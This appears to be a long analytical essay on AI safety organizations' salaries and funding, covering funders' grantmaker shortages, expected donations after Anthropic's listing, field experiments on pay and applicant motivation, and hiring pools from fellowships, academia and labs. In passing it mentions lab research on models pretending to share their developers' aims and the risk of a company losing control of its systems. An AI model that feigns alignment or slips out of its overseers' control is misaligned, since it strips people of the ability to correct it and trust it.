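V is high when good people are scarce and money is plentiful, and close to 1 when money is scarce. Much of the disagreement about pay is about which of these situations AI safety is in.

The largest funder believes that people are scarcer than money. Its technical safety team tripled in size in 2025, and its grants rose from $40m in 2024 to over $140m. The team estimates that impact per dollar stayed about the same. It should have fallen if the best opportunities had already had enough money.

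In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving told potential applicants that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. It had often hired fewer people than planned, and it extended the spring round's deadline because too few people had applied. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in the first year. A post like that belongs near the bottom of the table, since even if employing the grantmaker cost $500,000, that would be less than 2% of the money.

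Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money could take years to spend for lack of grantmakers. These sources aren't independent, because Hazell works at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving was also advertising jobs when it described the shortage.

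Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applicants when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more good applications, many from organizations that needed more than the fund could give. One critic of Coefficient Giving's account named five organizations, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research, that he thought could each make good use of another $10m.

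Coefficient Giving answered that a good organization might still lack money for several reasons. It might want other funders, whose money is scarcer. It might be waiting for staff to review its request. Or the extra work might be worth doing but less valuable than other uses of the money.

Both accounts can be true at once. When there are too few grantmakers, money piles up in foundations while founders waiting for grants are short of funds. So evidence that a funder can't spend its money fast enough supports higher pay for grantmakers. It supports higher pay for researchers only if money would still be left over after someone had read all the applications.

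There is less evidence on that. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on the same team when Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety grants. But he added that when his colleagues looked for the opportunities they were missing, they were surprised at how few excellent projects were ready for a grant. METR has also had trouble finding researchers at up to $503,000, which suggests the most experienced people are scarce.

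Coefficient Giving has estimated something close to V. It says the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollar from Good Ventures, because Good Ventures isn't well placed to fund them. If that held for a single post, the expensive hire would need to be 1.2 to 1.5 times as good as the cheaper one if both posts filled at once, and 0.9 to 1.3 times as good if the cheaper post stayed empty for six months. The estimate covers whole grants and comes from the organization that recommends them, so it is a rough guide at best.

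The answer also depends on the kind of work. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for political campaigns and can do little to fund lobbying. Some critics expect donors with Anthropic shares to prefer technical research to campaigns against AI companies. An advocacy group should probably assume that money will stay scarce, and so pay lean salaries. A technical group that needs one rare specialist has a stronger case for paying a high salary, at least for that post.

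### Donations after the Anthropic listing

Anthropic raised a record $81.3bn when it listed on November 19, 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money belongs to the company, so donations will come from founders, employees and early investors as they sell or give away their shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have made legally non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their wealth. Those pledges were worth about $37.8bn in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380bn, and the share price has risen steeply since.

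Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370bn in philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that if donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give nearly $40bn. He likened this to four or five Gates Foundations, but said it was less than a tenth of all American giving. He also said that nobody really knows what will happen, since Anthropic's donors are just a lot of individuals.

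Stan (2026) stressed in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the estimate is a projection and depends on both companies listing, and only Anthropic has done so. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, Geneva Global, a consultancy that advises donors, expects the new donors to behave like earlier ones and give away closer to the minimum, which for American private foundations is normally about 5% of their assets a year. That rate would halve the $37bn to $18.5bn.

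The money will also arrive in stages because of the limits on when staff can sell. An employee with $10m in shares who planned to donate half of them could raise at most $1m on the first day of trading, before tax.

AI safety will get only part of this money. Fortune (2026) reported that organizers held informal dinners at AI companies, including OpenAI, to interest staff in factory farming as a cause. A related campaign raised $2.3m for farm animals. Still, if AI safety organizations received only 1% of $40bn a year, they would get $400m, about as much as Coefficient Giving gave the field in 2025.

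The new donors will need advisers, and it isn't clear where they will come from. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Habryka argues that building a foundation takes years and that foundations rarely attract the best evaluators. Habryka's platform pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $5m earns $100,000. This is a form of market-rate pay for grantmakers, and if it works, it should also shorten founders' wait for funding.

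A founder whose 18-month grant begins in January 2027 will need new money by the middle of 2028. Anthropic's staff will probably have had several chances to sell shares by then, so the founder can reasonably hope for more funders than there were in 2025. But it would be unwise to offer salaries that the organization could keep paying only if those new funders appear.

### What if AI valuations fall?

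Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026 and published it after the Anthropic listing. It begins with the chance that frontier labs lose most of their value or revenue, for example 80%, within two years. One person who commented on the draft thought the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, put it at 10%, which was lower than the commenter would have guessed. One person's instinct and one chatbot's answer are too little evidence to base a budget on, but even a 10% chance is too high to ignore when a first grant also lasts about two years.

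Chen suspects that AI safety funders would lose a lot in a crash in AI shares. Lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation obviously would, and he thinks that older funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their money in AI. A crash could therefore cut donations from funders who seem independent of each other. In October, Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat* reported a sharp drop in AI stocks.

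One reply to Chen was that a crash might not matter so much, because funding would be worth less if AI progress had stalled. That could be right for the field as a whole, but an organization that had promised four people salaries would still have to find its next grant, and existing AI models would still need testing.

A crash would also make people cheaper to hire. If OpenAI's shares lost 80% of their value, the mid-level researcher's $660,000 in equity would be worth $132,000, and the total package, including $340,000 in cash, would fall from $1 million to $472,000. The midpoint of METR's salary range would then be over 80% of the package, compared with about 40% now. An organization that had matched lab pay at the peak would still be paying peak salaries with less money coming in, and cutting salaries is much harder than not raising them.

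New organizations can prepare for this by keeping a reserve, but higher salaries require a larger one. Six months of pay for a team of four costs $375,000 at $150,000 each and $625,000 at $250,000 each, which is about a fifth of a $2m grant in the first case and almost a third in the second. A founder who wants one expensive specialist could offer part of the pay as a yearly bonus that depends on funding. The specialist would take on some of the risk and would probably ask for higher total pay in return.

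## Does higher pay attract less committed people?

Some defenders of low pay expect it to keep out applicants who mainly want money. Economists have worked out when this should happen and tested it in real hiring drives in rural Mexico, Zambia and Uganda. A year's pay for any of those jobs was less than a mid-level OpenAI researcher earns in a week.

### The theory

A person who cares about an organization's mission gets something from the job besides money, so they may accept less than they could earn elsewhere. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) gives a standard model of such workers. When an employer and its staff want the same thing, the employer has less need for bonuses and other performance pay. But the match can also entrench conservatism, presumably because people who chose an organization for its mission resist changing it.

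This result concerns how to motivate people. It doesn't show that a low salary is a good way to find them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, model the decision to apply more directly. Leaving out some details, a person wants the job if:

salary + value they place on the mission ≥ what they could earn elsewhere

The table below illustrates the implications with four imaginary researchers. The third column is the yearly pay each would give up to work on AI safety.

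| Researcher | Could earn elsewhere | Would give up | Lowest salary they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| B | $400,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| C | $200,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| D | $200,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

An organization that offers everyone $150,000 hires C and D, even though D cares as little as B, and misses A, who cares as much as C. Raising the salary to $250,000 adds only A. A flat low salary mostly screens out people with good alternatives, whatever their motives.

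The Long-Term Future Fund's 70% heuristic does better here. It would offer A and B $280,000 and C and D $140,000, and only A and C would accept. But the fund has to guess correctly what each person could earn, and the result depends on the numbers in the table. For example, D would also accept if D were willing to give up $70,000.

In a large population, the effect of higher pay on applicants' commitment depends on whether earning power and commitment go together. Dal Bó and colleagues show that higher pay lowers applicants' average commitment if the two are unrelated, and raises it if committed people tend to have much better alternatives. Nobody can tell from theory alone which case applies to a given job market.

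### Mexico: a higher salary

In 2011 the Mexican government hired 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly assigned 65 recruitment sites to announce a salary of 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and 41 to announce 3,750. In all, 2,254 people took a three-hour exam that measured intelligence, personality and motivation.

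The higher salary attracted more able applicants. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs than applicants at the low-salary sites, who had averaged about 3,480. They also scored about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on an intelligence test.

The applicants drawn by higher pay were no less committed. They scored higher overall on a questionnaire about public service, and in particular on compassion and belief in social justice. Job applicants have a reason to look public-spirited, perhaps a slightly stronger one where the pay is better. Dal Bó and colleagues checked for exaggerated answers and found little sign of them, but they did not study the new hires at work, so we can't tell from the experiment who worked harder.

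Higher pay also helped to fill posts. Selected candidates were 35% more likely to end up in the job at the higher salary. The high-salary sites also drew 26% more applicants, though that difference could easily be due to chance. When candidates turned down 3,750 pesos, the program called them back a few days later and offered 5,000. Some then accepted, which shows they had been willing to do the work at the higher salary.

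### Zambia: the promise of a career

In 2010 Zambia's health ministry created a new job visiting rural households, giving basic care and referring patients to clinics. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, randomly divided 48 districts into two equal groups. In one, the recruitment posters advertised skills and a career that could lead to becoming a nurse or clinical officer. In the other, the posters read "Want to serve your community?" Neither poster mentioned pay, which the government had not yet set, so the experiment tested the effect of career prospects, not salaries.

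The researchers interviewed 1,585 eligible applicants. Those who saw the career poster had better exam results and were more likely to want a higher-ranked job within ten years. They also scored lower on a measure of concern for the community, 2.34 against 2.51. A gap that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the posters made no difference, so the evidence that the career message put off committed people is weak.

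Selection panels then chose mostly from the applicants with the best exam results. In this top group, concern for the community was about the same under both posters. Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a theory much like the one above. A very able person has good alternatives, so if they apply for a modestly paid health job, they probably care a lot about it. Their estimates fit this theory but are too imprecise to confirm it.

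The people hired through the career poster made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. Everyone hired had trained together for a year and heard the same facts about promotion, so the difference came from who had applied and been chosen rather than from better incentives on the job.

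James Wintrup criticized the trial in 2021 as an example of the harm randomized experiments can do. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood it. Their dispute is mainly about the ethics and uses of such trials.

### Uganda: an advertised maximum

The best evidence for the screening argument comes from Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, recruits women there to work part-time as health promoters. They give health advice, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell soap, medicines and household goods for a small profit. Their monthly earnings vary widely.

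Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, used this variation to advertise the same job with different earnings. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, women in some villages were told they would earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), in others up to 30,000 (about $9), and in the rest at least 7,000 (about $2). In one experiment, 6,845 women were asked what they thought of the job, and in another, 4,863 women could apply for it.

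The summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants. About 40% of women in the comparison group thought the job put making money before helping the community, and the share was 7 percentage points higher among those who saw the 200,000-shilling figure. Higher advertised earnings made women who had done voluntary health work less likely to apply, and women who hadn't more likely to.

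The women hired through the low-earnings leaflet did more checks on mothers and got higher performance scores. Those hired through the high-earnings leaflet were about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. J-PAL reports this as a 72% higher rate, which implies that roughly a third of them quit, compared with a fifth of the low-earnings group.

Deserranno attributes the difference in quitting to motivation, since she finds that the most socially motivated women stay longer and perform better. But a woman who expected 200,000 shillings and earned far less had another reason to leave. Ashraf and colleagues cite what appears to be the same 14-point difference as an effect of disappointment about earnings. Both explanations may be partly right. A founder who offers $250,000 and pays it would not disappoint anyone in this way, so the quitting result is weaker evidence against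 high salaries than the change in who applied, which happened before anyone had been paid.

### Why do the results differ?

| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Salary | Career or community message | Advertised earnings |
| People studied | 2,254 applicants | 1,585 applicants | 4,863 women who could apply |
| Commitment of applicants when pay or prospects were better | Higher | Perhaps lower on average, about equal at the top | Lower |
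| Work of the people hired | Not measured | Better | Worse |

The Ugandan women knew little about a job that was part charity and part sales, so they used the earnings to guess which part mattered more. In Zambia the two posters led people to expect different career prospects, but the same pay and kind of work. The Mexican jobs were in a government program, and a salary of 5,000 pesos was unlikely to make applicants think it was a business.

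How the employer chose among applicants also mattered. Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people for each post and favored the most able. If they had picked at random, any average drop in commitment among applicants would have shown up among the people hired. In Uganda, BRAC's recruiter had less choice, with only two or three applicants for each vacancy.

The studies also measured commitment differently. The Mexican questionnaire asked people about their values, the Zambian measure combined a question about staying in the community with a picture test of how closely applicants identified with it, and one of the Ugandan comparisons used past volunteering. Past volunteering is harder to exaggerate than an opinion, which is a reason to take the Ugandan result seriously even though it differs from the others.

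In a further experiment, *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues studied government workers in Sierra Leone who advise farmers. They found that financial incentives and community monitoring both helped, with little sign that money displaced other motives. On recruitment they report "no good news". So paying people already in the job did little harm to their motivation, but this is weak evidence about who would apply at a higher salary.

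### What do scientists give up?

Biologists finishing their postdocs often receive several job offers at once. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the offers made to each person and found that firms that let their scientists publish paid 25% less on average.

The result depends on comparing offers to the same person, probably because the best scientists get offers with both high pay and freedom to publish, while weaker ones get neither. Comparing different people would then show little or no pay discount for the freedom to publish, even though each scientist faces one among their own offers.

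Comparing average pay at nonprofits and companies has a similar flaw. Suppose nonprofit researchers earn $200,000 on average and company researchers earn $400,000. If the nonprofit researchers could all have earned $400,000, they gave up half of their potential pay. If most of them could have earned only $220,000, they gave up very little. To tell these cases apart, an economist has to follow people who change sector or, like Stern, see all the offers that one person received. The AI safety salary figures come from tax returns and job advertisements, which show what an employer pays but not what its staff turned down.

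A 25% discount is close to the 30% that the Long-Term Future Fund expected of its grantees, but small next to the pay gap with frontier labs. A researcher who took 25% less than a $1m package would still earn $750,000, while the midpoint of FAR.AI's range is $200,000. However, Stern measured the average discount at employers that let scientists publish, and some scientists would surely have accepted a larger one. Publishing also builds a reputation that can raise later pay, so part of the discount may be an investment in a career.

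### Do these results apply to AI safety jobs?

Most of the people in these experiments had few alternatives. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and even the lower salary was more than about two thirds of the local population earned. In Zambia, about half of those with the required schooling were out of work or in unpaid work. AI safety organizations often want people who have a very good job or could easily get one. The higher salary in Mexico was also only 33% above the lower one, a far smaller gap than the one between most AI safety organizations and the labs.

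This difference in alternatives partly weakens the worry about money-seekers. A researcher who takes a nonprofit salary of $300,000 over a lab package worth $670,000, counting the equity at half its face value, gives up $370,000 a year. Few people who mainly want money would do that. But a software engineer who now earns $200,000 would get a 50% raise, and so might an operations manager or a policy analyst. Accepting the salary would not show that they are committed. If the theory is right, a founder takes less risk by paying that much to a researcher whom labs are trying to hire than by paying it to everyone.

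Applicants know little about a new organization, as they did about the Ugandan job. People who follow AI safety know what METR does, so they are unlikely to conclude from a $503,000 salary that it is a commercial company. A four-person startup with a vague website could easily give that impression, especially if it is a for-profit that offers shares. A founder can address this while still offering a good salary by explaining clearly what the work is for. BRAC responded to the Ugandan findings by emphasizing volunteering more and earnings less when it recruited, and the Zambian posters changed who applied through wording alone.

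Founders can also ask about commitment directly in interviews, as Anthropic reportedly does. Past behavior is probably a better guide than interview answers, though it can be unfair to, for example, someone who did no unpaid safety research because they had to earn a living.

One argument for lean pay is that the results of safety research are hard to measure. A charity can count household visits and weigh children, but it is much harder to tell whether a researcher spent a year on the most useful safety question or on one that would impress a future employer. The employer therefore has to rely more on staff wanting the right things, and one uncommitted hire could do more damage than in Zambia. Researchers on a small team also have a lot of freedom to choose their own questions. None of the experiments covered work like this.

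Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varied pay in AI safety hiring. An organization hiring four people could hardly run its own, since even the Mexican study, with 106 recruitment sites, was too small to establish whether a higher salary increased the number of applicants.

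## Whom can a new organization hire across the pay gap?

Many of the people a new AI safety organization might hire could join without a pay cut. The table shows how yearly pay would change for someone who accepts $150,000, the lowest salary in the worked example. The software engineer's current pay is an assumption, and the OpenAI figures split cash and equity as before.

| Candidate | Yearly pay now | Change at $150,000 |
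|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | about $50,000 | +$100,000 |
| MATS fellow, stipend at a yearly rate | $76,800 | +$73,000 |
| Engineer at an ordinary software company | $200,000 | −$50,000 |
| Mid-level OpenAI researcher, cash only | $340,000 | −$190,000 |
| Mid-level OpenAI researcher, equity in full | $1m | −$850,000 |

If pay were the only factor, postdocs and fellows would accept a new organization's offer, engineers would hesitate and lab staff would decline. Hiring roughly follows this pattern, but candidates also consider other things, and some of the best-funded employers in the field still can't fill their posts.

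### What does a candidate weigh besides pay?

Nonprofits attract people with their mission, but a lab can offer a mission too. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very powerful future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 because he thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then took almost the same job at Anthropic. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes the move as a sign that an AI company's safety record could help it recruit. A new nonprofit may be competing for people like Leike against an employer that offers both a safety mission and valuable shares.

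Nonprofits have a clearer advantage in independence and the freedom to speak. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that outsiders need to show that independent checks are possible. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that labs discourage current staff from talking about extinction risk, mostly through workplace culture, and that some people resign so they can speak. Current staff aren't entirely silent, though, and Benton cites a public statement by Evan Hubinger, his manager at Anthropic, that the chance of AI killing everyone is above 10%.

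Labs have the advantage in models and compute. Employers told MATS that nobody outside a lab can study one kind of safety work, making a product less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. METR has some of this access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and receives free use of the companies' models. A four-person startup probably has no such arrangement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving independent auditors the same access to frontier models as employees, which would help auditors more than other new organizations.

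Short grants also put people off. One MATS alumnus wrote in 2024 that working on them was "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Another described independent research as grueling and lonely. A founder can ease the loneliness by hiring two people at once, but can't promise anyone a job beyond the end of the grant.

For a foreign researcher, the visa can matter more than the salary. US companies usually have to enter a yearly lottery for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Nonprofit research organizations can be exempt, so they can sometimes hire someone who lost the lottery when a lab entered them. A policy or training group may not qualify for the exemption. A worker on this visa who loses their job because a grant runs out normally has 60 days to find another employer, so a short runway is riskier for them than for a citizen.

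A job at a famous lab also helps with getting later jobs. One MATS alumnus who was about to join Anthropic in 2024 listed the chance to do useful safety research among his reasons, followed by career capital and savings. Having worked at METR probably helps a similar amount by now. Someone who joins an unknown organization depends more on publishing good work there to get their next job.

### Fellows and recent graduates

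Fellowship graduates are the cheapest researchers to hire and seem to be among the most willing to accept lower pay. In 2024, MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programs, a little under half of the total. Thirty percent said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was then about $4,800 a month.

The same survey has the closest thing to data on job offers. Among alumni who got past a first interview and gave details, 64% accepted an offer. Some of the other 36% may never have received one, so the share who turned down every offer was probably much smaller. The survey had no question about whether the employer was a lab or a nonprofit.

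That gap in the data also makes it hard to tell where graduates end up. In 2024, 49% of the alumni were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. But people on labs' safety teams generally counted themselves in the 49%.

MATS did give a breakdown for a group that continued into an extension program in 2024. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD, 6% worked at technical safety organizations and 17% had not found a job. Most had hoped to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case in which one of them succeeded. Hardly any of the group, then, seem to have had the chance to choose a lab salary over a nonprofit job.

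About 4.5% of 647 alumni and current fellows from nine fellowships, including MATS, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, according to one person's quick estimate from their profiles. That is around 30 people.

In a later MATS survey, from 2025, MATS counted 94% of respondents in the most recent cohort as working at an AI safety organization and 100% as working at a frontier lab. The two categories evidently overlap, so these figures don't give the share at nonprofits. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

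A founder with $150,000 to offer will probably find plenty of willing fellows, but finding time to supervise them is harder. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to train them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organizations hire people who need almost no supervision.

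Job listings show the same preference. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles on the public hiring pages of eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had a senior title. Organizations fill many senior jobs without advertising them, so the true share of senior jobs may be higher.

### Academics

Postdocs and new PhDs gain the most in cash, and AI safety organizations hire them. METR hired researchers from top PhD programs in the first half of 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has also described hiring one person partway through a computer science PhD and another straight after an undergraduate degree.

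For academics, the main deterrent is usually the career they would give up. A postdoc who expects a faculty job may not want to spend two years at an organization that might close. A tenured professor would give up a permanent post and, at Berkeley, possibly a salary of $300,000. A founder could offer a professor a part-time or advisory role, but a part-time adviser can't lead a research team.

Universities also compete for the same young researchers. In the MATS extension group, more than three times as many people were studying for a PhD as were working at technical safety organizations. PhD stipends are low, so money can't have attracted them, but some may have started a PhD because no safety organization would hire them.

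### Software engineers and other professionals

An engineer who earns $200,000 would take a 25% pay cut at a salary of $150,000 and no cut at the middle of FAR.AI's range. The 25% cut is close to the one that biologists in Stern's study accepted in return for the freedom to publish. Many engineers who care about AI risk could probably accept it, although it would be harder for those with a family or a mortgage.

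Getting hired may be a bigger obstacle than the pay. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and operations, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. All of them were already trying to enter the field, so the sample leaves out engineers who saw the salary and never applied.

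Employers told MATS that they put the most trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from a colleague they know. An engineer from outside the field has neither. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does. At a salary of $150,000 a year, a trial costs about $11,500 in pay. It suits a fellow between jobs much better than an engineer who would have to resign or use up a year's vacation.

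### Lab staff

People occasionally leave a lab for a nonprofit. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in August 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He wrote that some friends and family found the decision strange. He enjoyed his old job but thinks there is a "terrifying chance" that AI will cause immense harm within five years. At METR he plans to study how AI models develop the wrong aims during training.

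Benton's and Engels's moves to METR are good evidence that some researchers will give up lab equity, but much weaker evidence that a new organization could hire them. METR's base salaries roughly match OpenAI's, and its work already influences the labs. Nobody has published how much either of them gave up, and nobody counts the people who considered the same move and stayed.

Researchers who quit a lab in protest don't always take nonprofit jobs. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) describes a growing list of researchers who have resigned over safety or governance. A founder could approach people like these, since they have already given up a lab salary.

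Chris Painter, METR's president, suggested to Business Insider that more lab staff might join outside evaluators if the law gave evaluators a formal role. US lawmakers were then discussing a bill that would require developers of large models to undergo outside safety audits. If he is right, doubt that outsiders can change anything deters some lab staff more than the pay does.

### People with savings or vested equity

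Someone who has already made money at a lab can afford a low salary. Suppose an Anthropic employee had $10m in vested shares when the company listed. Selling the permitted 10% on the first day and 35% after the 2026 results would raise $4.5m before tax at the listing price. That equals 30 years' pay at $150,000, so earning $150,000 instead of $250,000 would matter little to them.

Unvested shares still matter. If the same employee has another $3m due to vest over the next two years, a founder might do better to ask when the last large block vests than to offer another $50,000.

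It is too early to know how many wealthy lab employees will move to nonprofits, because Anthropic's staff have only recently been able to sell their shares. Hiring them also creates a conflict of interest, because an evaluator who owns shares in the lab whose models they test gains if the results look good. An organization that does such testing would probably have to ask these employees to sell their shares, or else not let them test that lab's models.

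### Employers with money and empty posts

Beth Barnes told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR's main limit was people, not money. She wanted to make the team of about 35 many times larger and said METR could raise the money for it, according to 金融界. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about how AI models reason internally. He said he would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

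METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, is more positive. In it, METR thanks candidates for the strong interest that helped it hire excellent researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. Both accounts can be accurate, because METR may attract many good applicants and still not find enough people who can investigate a security incident inside a lab with little guidance.

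By its own account, Coefficient Giving also often ends up one grantmaker short when a strong candidate turns down an offer, instead of hiring the next best person. This seems to be the closest any AI safety employer has come to publishing data on refusals, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how many candidates refuse or whether they mention pay.

A commenter asked why an employer in such need couldn't choose from the many bright young people who want to work for effective altruist charities. He had understood that Coefficient Giving wanted people with six or more years of experience. Someone replied that some roles do need several years, but generalist grantmakers have joined straight from university and done well. The number of new juniors depends on how many experienced managers can take them on. Another reader pointed out that these graduates had all been to Harvard or Oxford.

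Coefficient Giving also looks for founders. It says it receives no promising applications for most of the projects it would like to fund, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies or better security software for AI models. So its staff sometimes design an organization, then try to persuade a suitable founder to take the money. This takes far more staff time than reading applications, and the funder advertised for recruiters to search for founders, with a $5,000 reward for a successful referral.

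A founder recruited this way is in a strong position to negotiate pay because the funder needs that particular person, whereas the funder can turn down a founder who applies with their own idea in favor of another applicant. Two organizations with grants of the same size could therefore pay quite different salaries.

### Does pay not matter, or are the skills rare?

Even if METR can't attract enough researchers with $503,000, I don't think it follows that money can't solve the hiring problem, or that a new organization may as well pay $150,000 and rely on its mission.

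METR's experience shows a shortage only at the salaries METR pays. OpenAI's mid-level researchers get about $1m, counting equity in full. METR has not tried paying that, though it could afford to for a while. Ten new hires at $1m each would cost about $11m a year with a loading factor of 1.1. If METR also paid its existing 35 staff at the midpoint of its range, its $71m in commitments would last about two and a half years. If it raised everyone to $1m to be fair, the money would last only about 17 months.

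METR hasn't done this, perhaps because it expects little benefit. Higher pay can't quickly produce more people with years of experience in a field this young, so in the short run it mostly moves them between employers.

The MATS interviews suggest that the scarce people are those who can choose a good research question, plan a project and supervise others. Employers called this judgment "research taste" and considered it the hardest skill to teach. They expected AI to make it scarcer. Senior engineers use AI coding tools well because they notice bad code, while juniors often accept it. Employers expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

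MATS describes its findings as impressions, and they come from only 23 interviews. But they are consistent with the job listings, METR's two accounts and Coefficient Giving's shortage of managers. Enough people seem willing to take most jobs at a new organization for $150,000. The exception is the research lead, the role where extra salary is most likely to change who accepts.

Six junior hires on salaries of $150,000 may produce little if no one supervises them. A founder who can supervise three people well might do better to hire three juniors, or one senior researcher and two or three juniors, and keep the rest of the money as runway.

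### How many safety staff work at the labs?

The labs employ many of the senior people whom new organizations want. In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion column, republished by Mint, reported an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up about 3.4%.

The columnist asked the labs for their own numbers, and when they declined, she commissioned the estimate from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people who do safety-related work. It counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It must also have missed staff who don't describe their work online.

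OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figure was too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic objected that safety work is part of all its main teams and that 119, the estimate for its own staff, "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing AI risks. xAI didn't reply. Because the companies won't publish numbers, their objection can't be checked, but a researcher who makes a product safer as part of another job could easily be missing from such a count.

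Even on the low estimate, Anthropic had more than three times as many safety staff as METR has employees. If METR wanted to double in size by hiring only from labs' safety teams, it would need to hire about 9% of the estimated 373 people on those teams, or 3.5% if the true number is 1,000.

### Is a hire from a lab's safety team a gain?

Suppose a researcher's safety work is worth 100 a year at a lab and would be worth the same at a nonprofit. If the researcher moves to the nonprofit and the lab hires a replacement from outside AI safety whose work is worth 80, the field's total rises by 80. If the lab leaves the post empty or hires an equally good person from another safety organization, the total doesn't change. The gain therefore depends on how the lab fills the vacancy and on whether the researcher's work is equally valuable in both places.

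People who favor working at labs argue that safety work is more valuable there because researchers can work on the newest models, with far more compute, and can put safety methods into products that millions of people use. An insider may also influence the company's decisions, or warn the public if something goes badly wrong. And if careful people leave, less careful ones may take their jobs. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues feel trapped by this last argument, because staying means they may take part in enormous harm.

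One critic who advises engineers never to work at a frontier lab disputes each of these points. He argues that the labs put safety research to commercial use, as when training models on human feedback made chatbots marketable. He doubts that junior staff would see the most alarming information, and says a whistleblower normally gets only one chance. He adds that the argument about less careful replacements assumes an employee is better than their replacement at making AI safe but no better at making it more powerful. If he is right, a lab's safety work is worth little, and almost any departure to a nonprofit is a gain.

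The critic also accepts that labs have produced important safety research, including work on how models can pretend to share their developers' aims. That makes it hard to believe that lab safety work has almost no value overall, but Benton's case for leaving doesn't depend on that claim. He argues that outside checks are missing and that political action depends on them, so one more researcher may matter more at METR than at Anthropic, which has over a hundred.

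Hiring from another safety nonprofit raises the same question, and people have argued over how many of METR's staff came from other safety work. Barnes wrote that only two or three had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. A critic replied that he recognized about half the names from four to eight years in the AI safety community. Barnes answered that most of the people he listed had been students, grantmakers or policy staff, though she conceded that she had overstated an earlier version of her claim. She then named about 30 people at Anthropic with years of technical safety experience elsewhere, to argue that Anthropic had taken more such people than METR had.

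### Working at a lab and donating

A lab employee who cares about AI risk could keep the job and donate instead of joining a nonprofit. Suppose a researcher donates $250,000 a year, enough to employ one person on a $200,000 salary if the total cost is 1.25 times salary. If the researcher took the nonprofit job, funders would lose the donation and also have to pay the $250,000, a difference of $500,000 a year in grant money.

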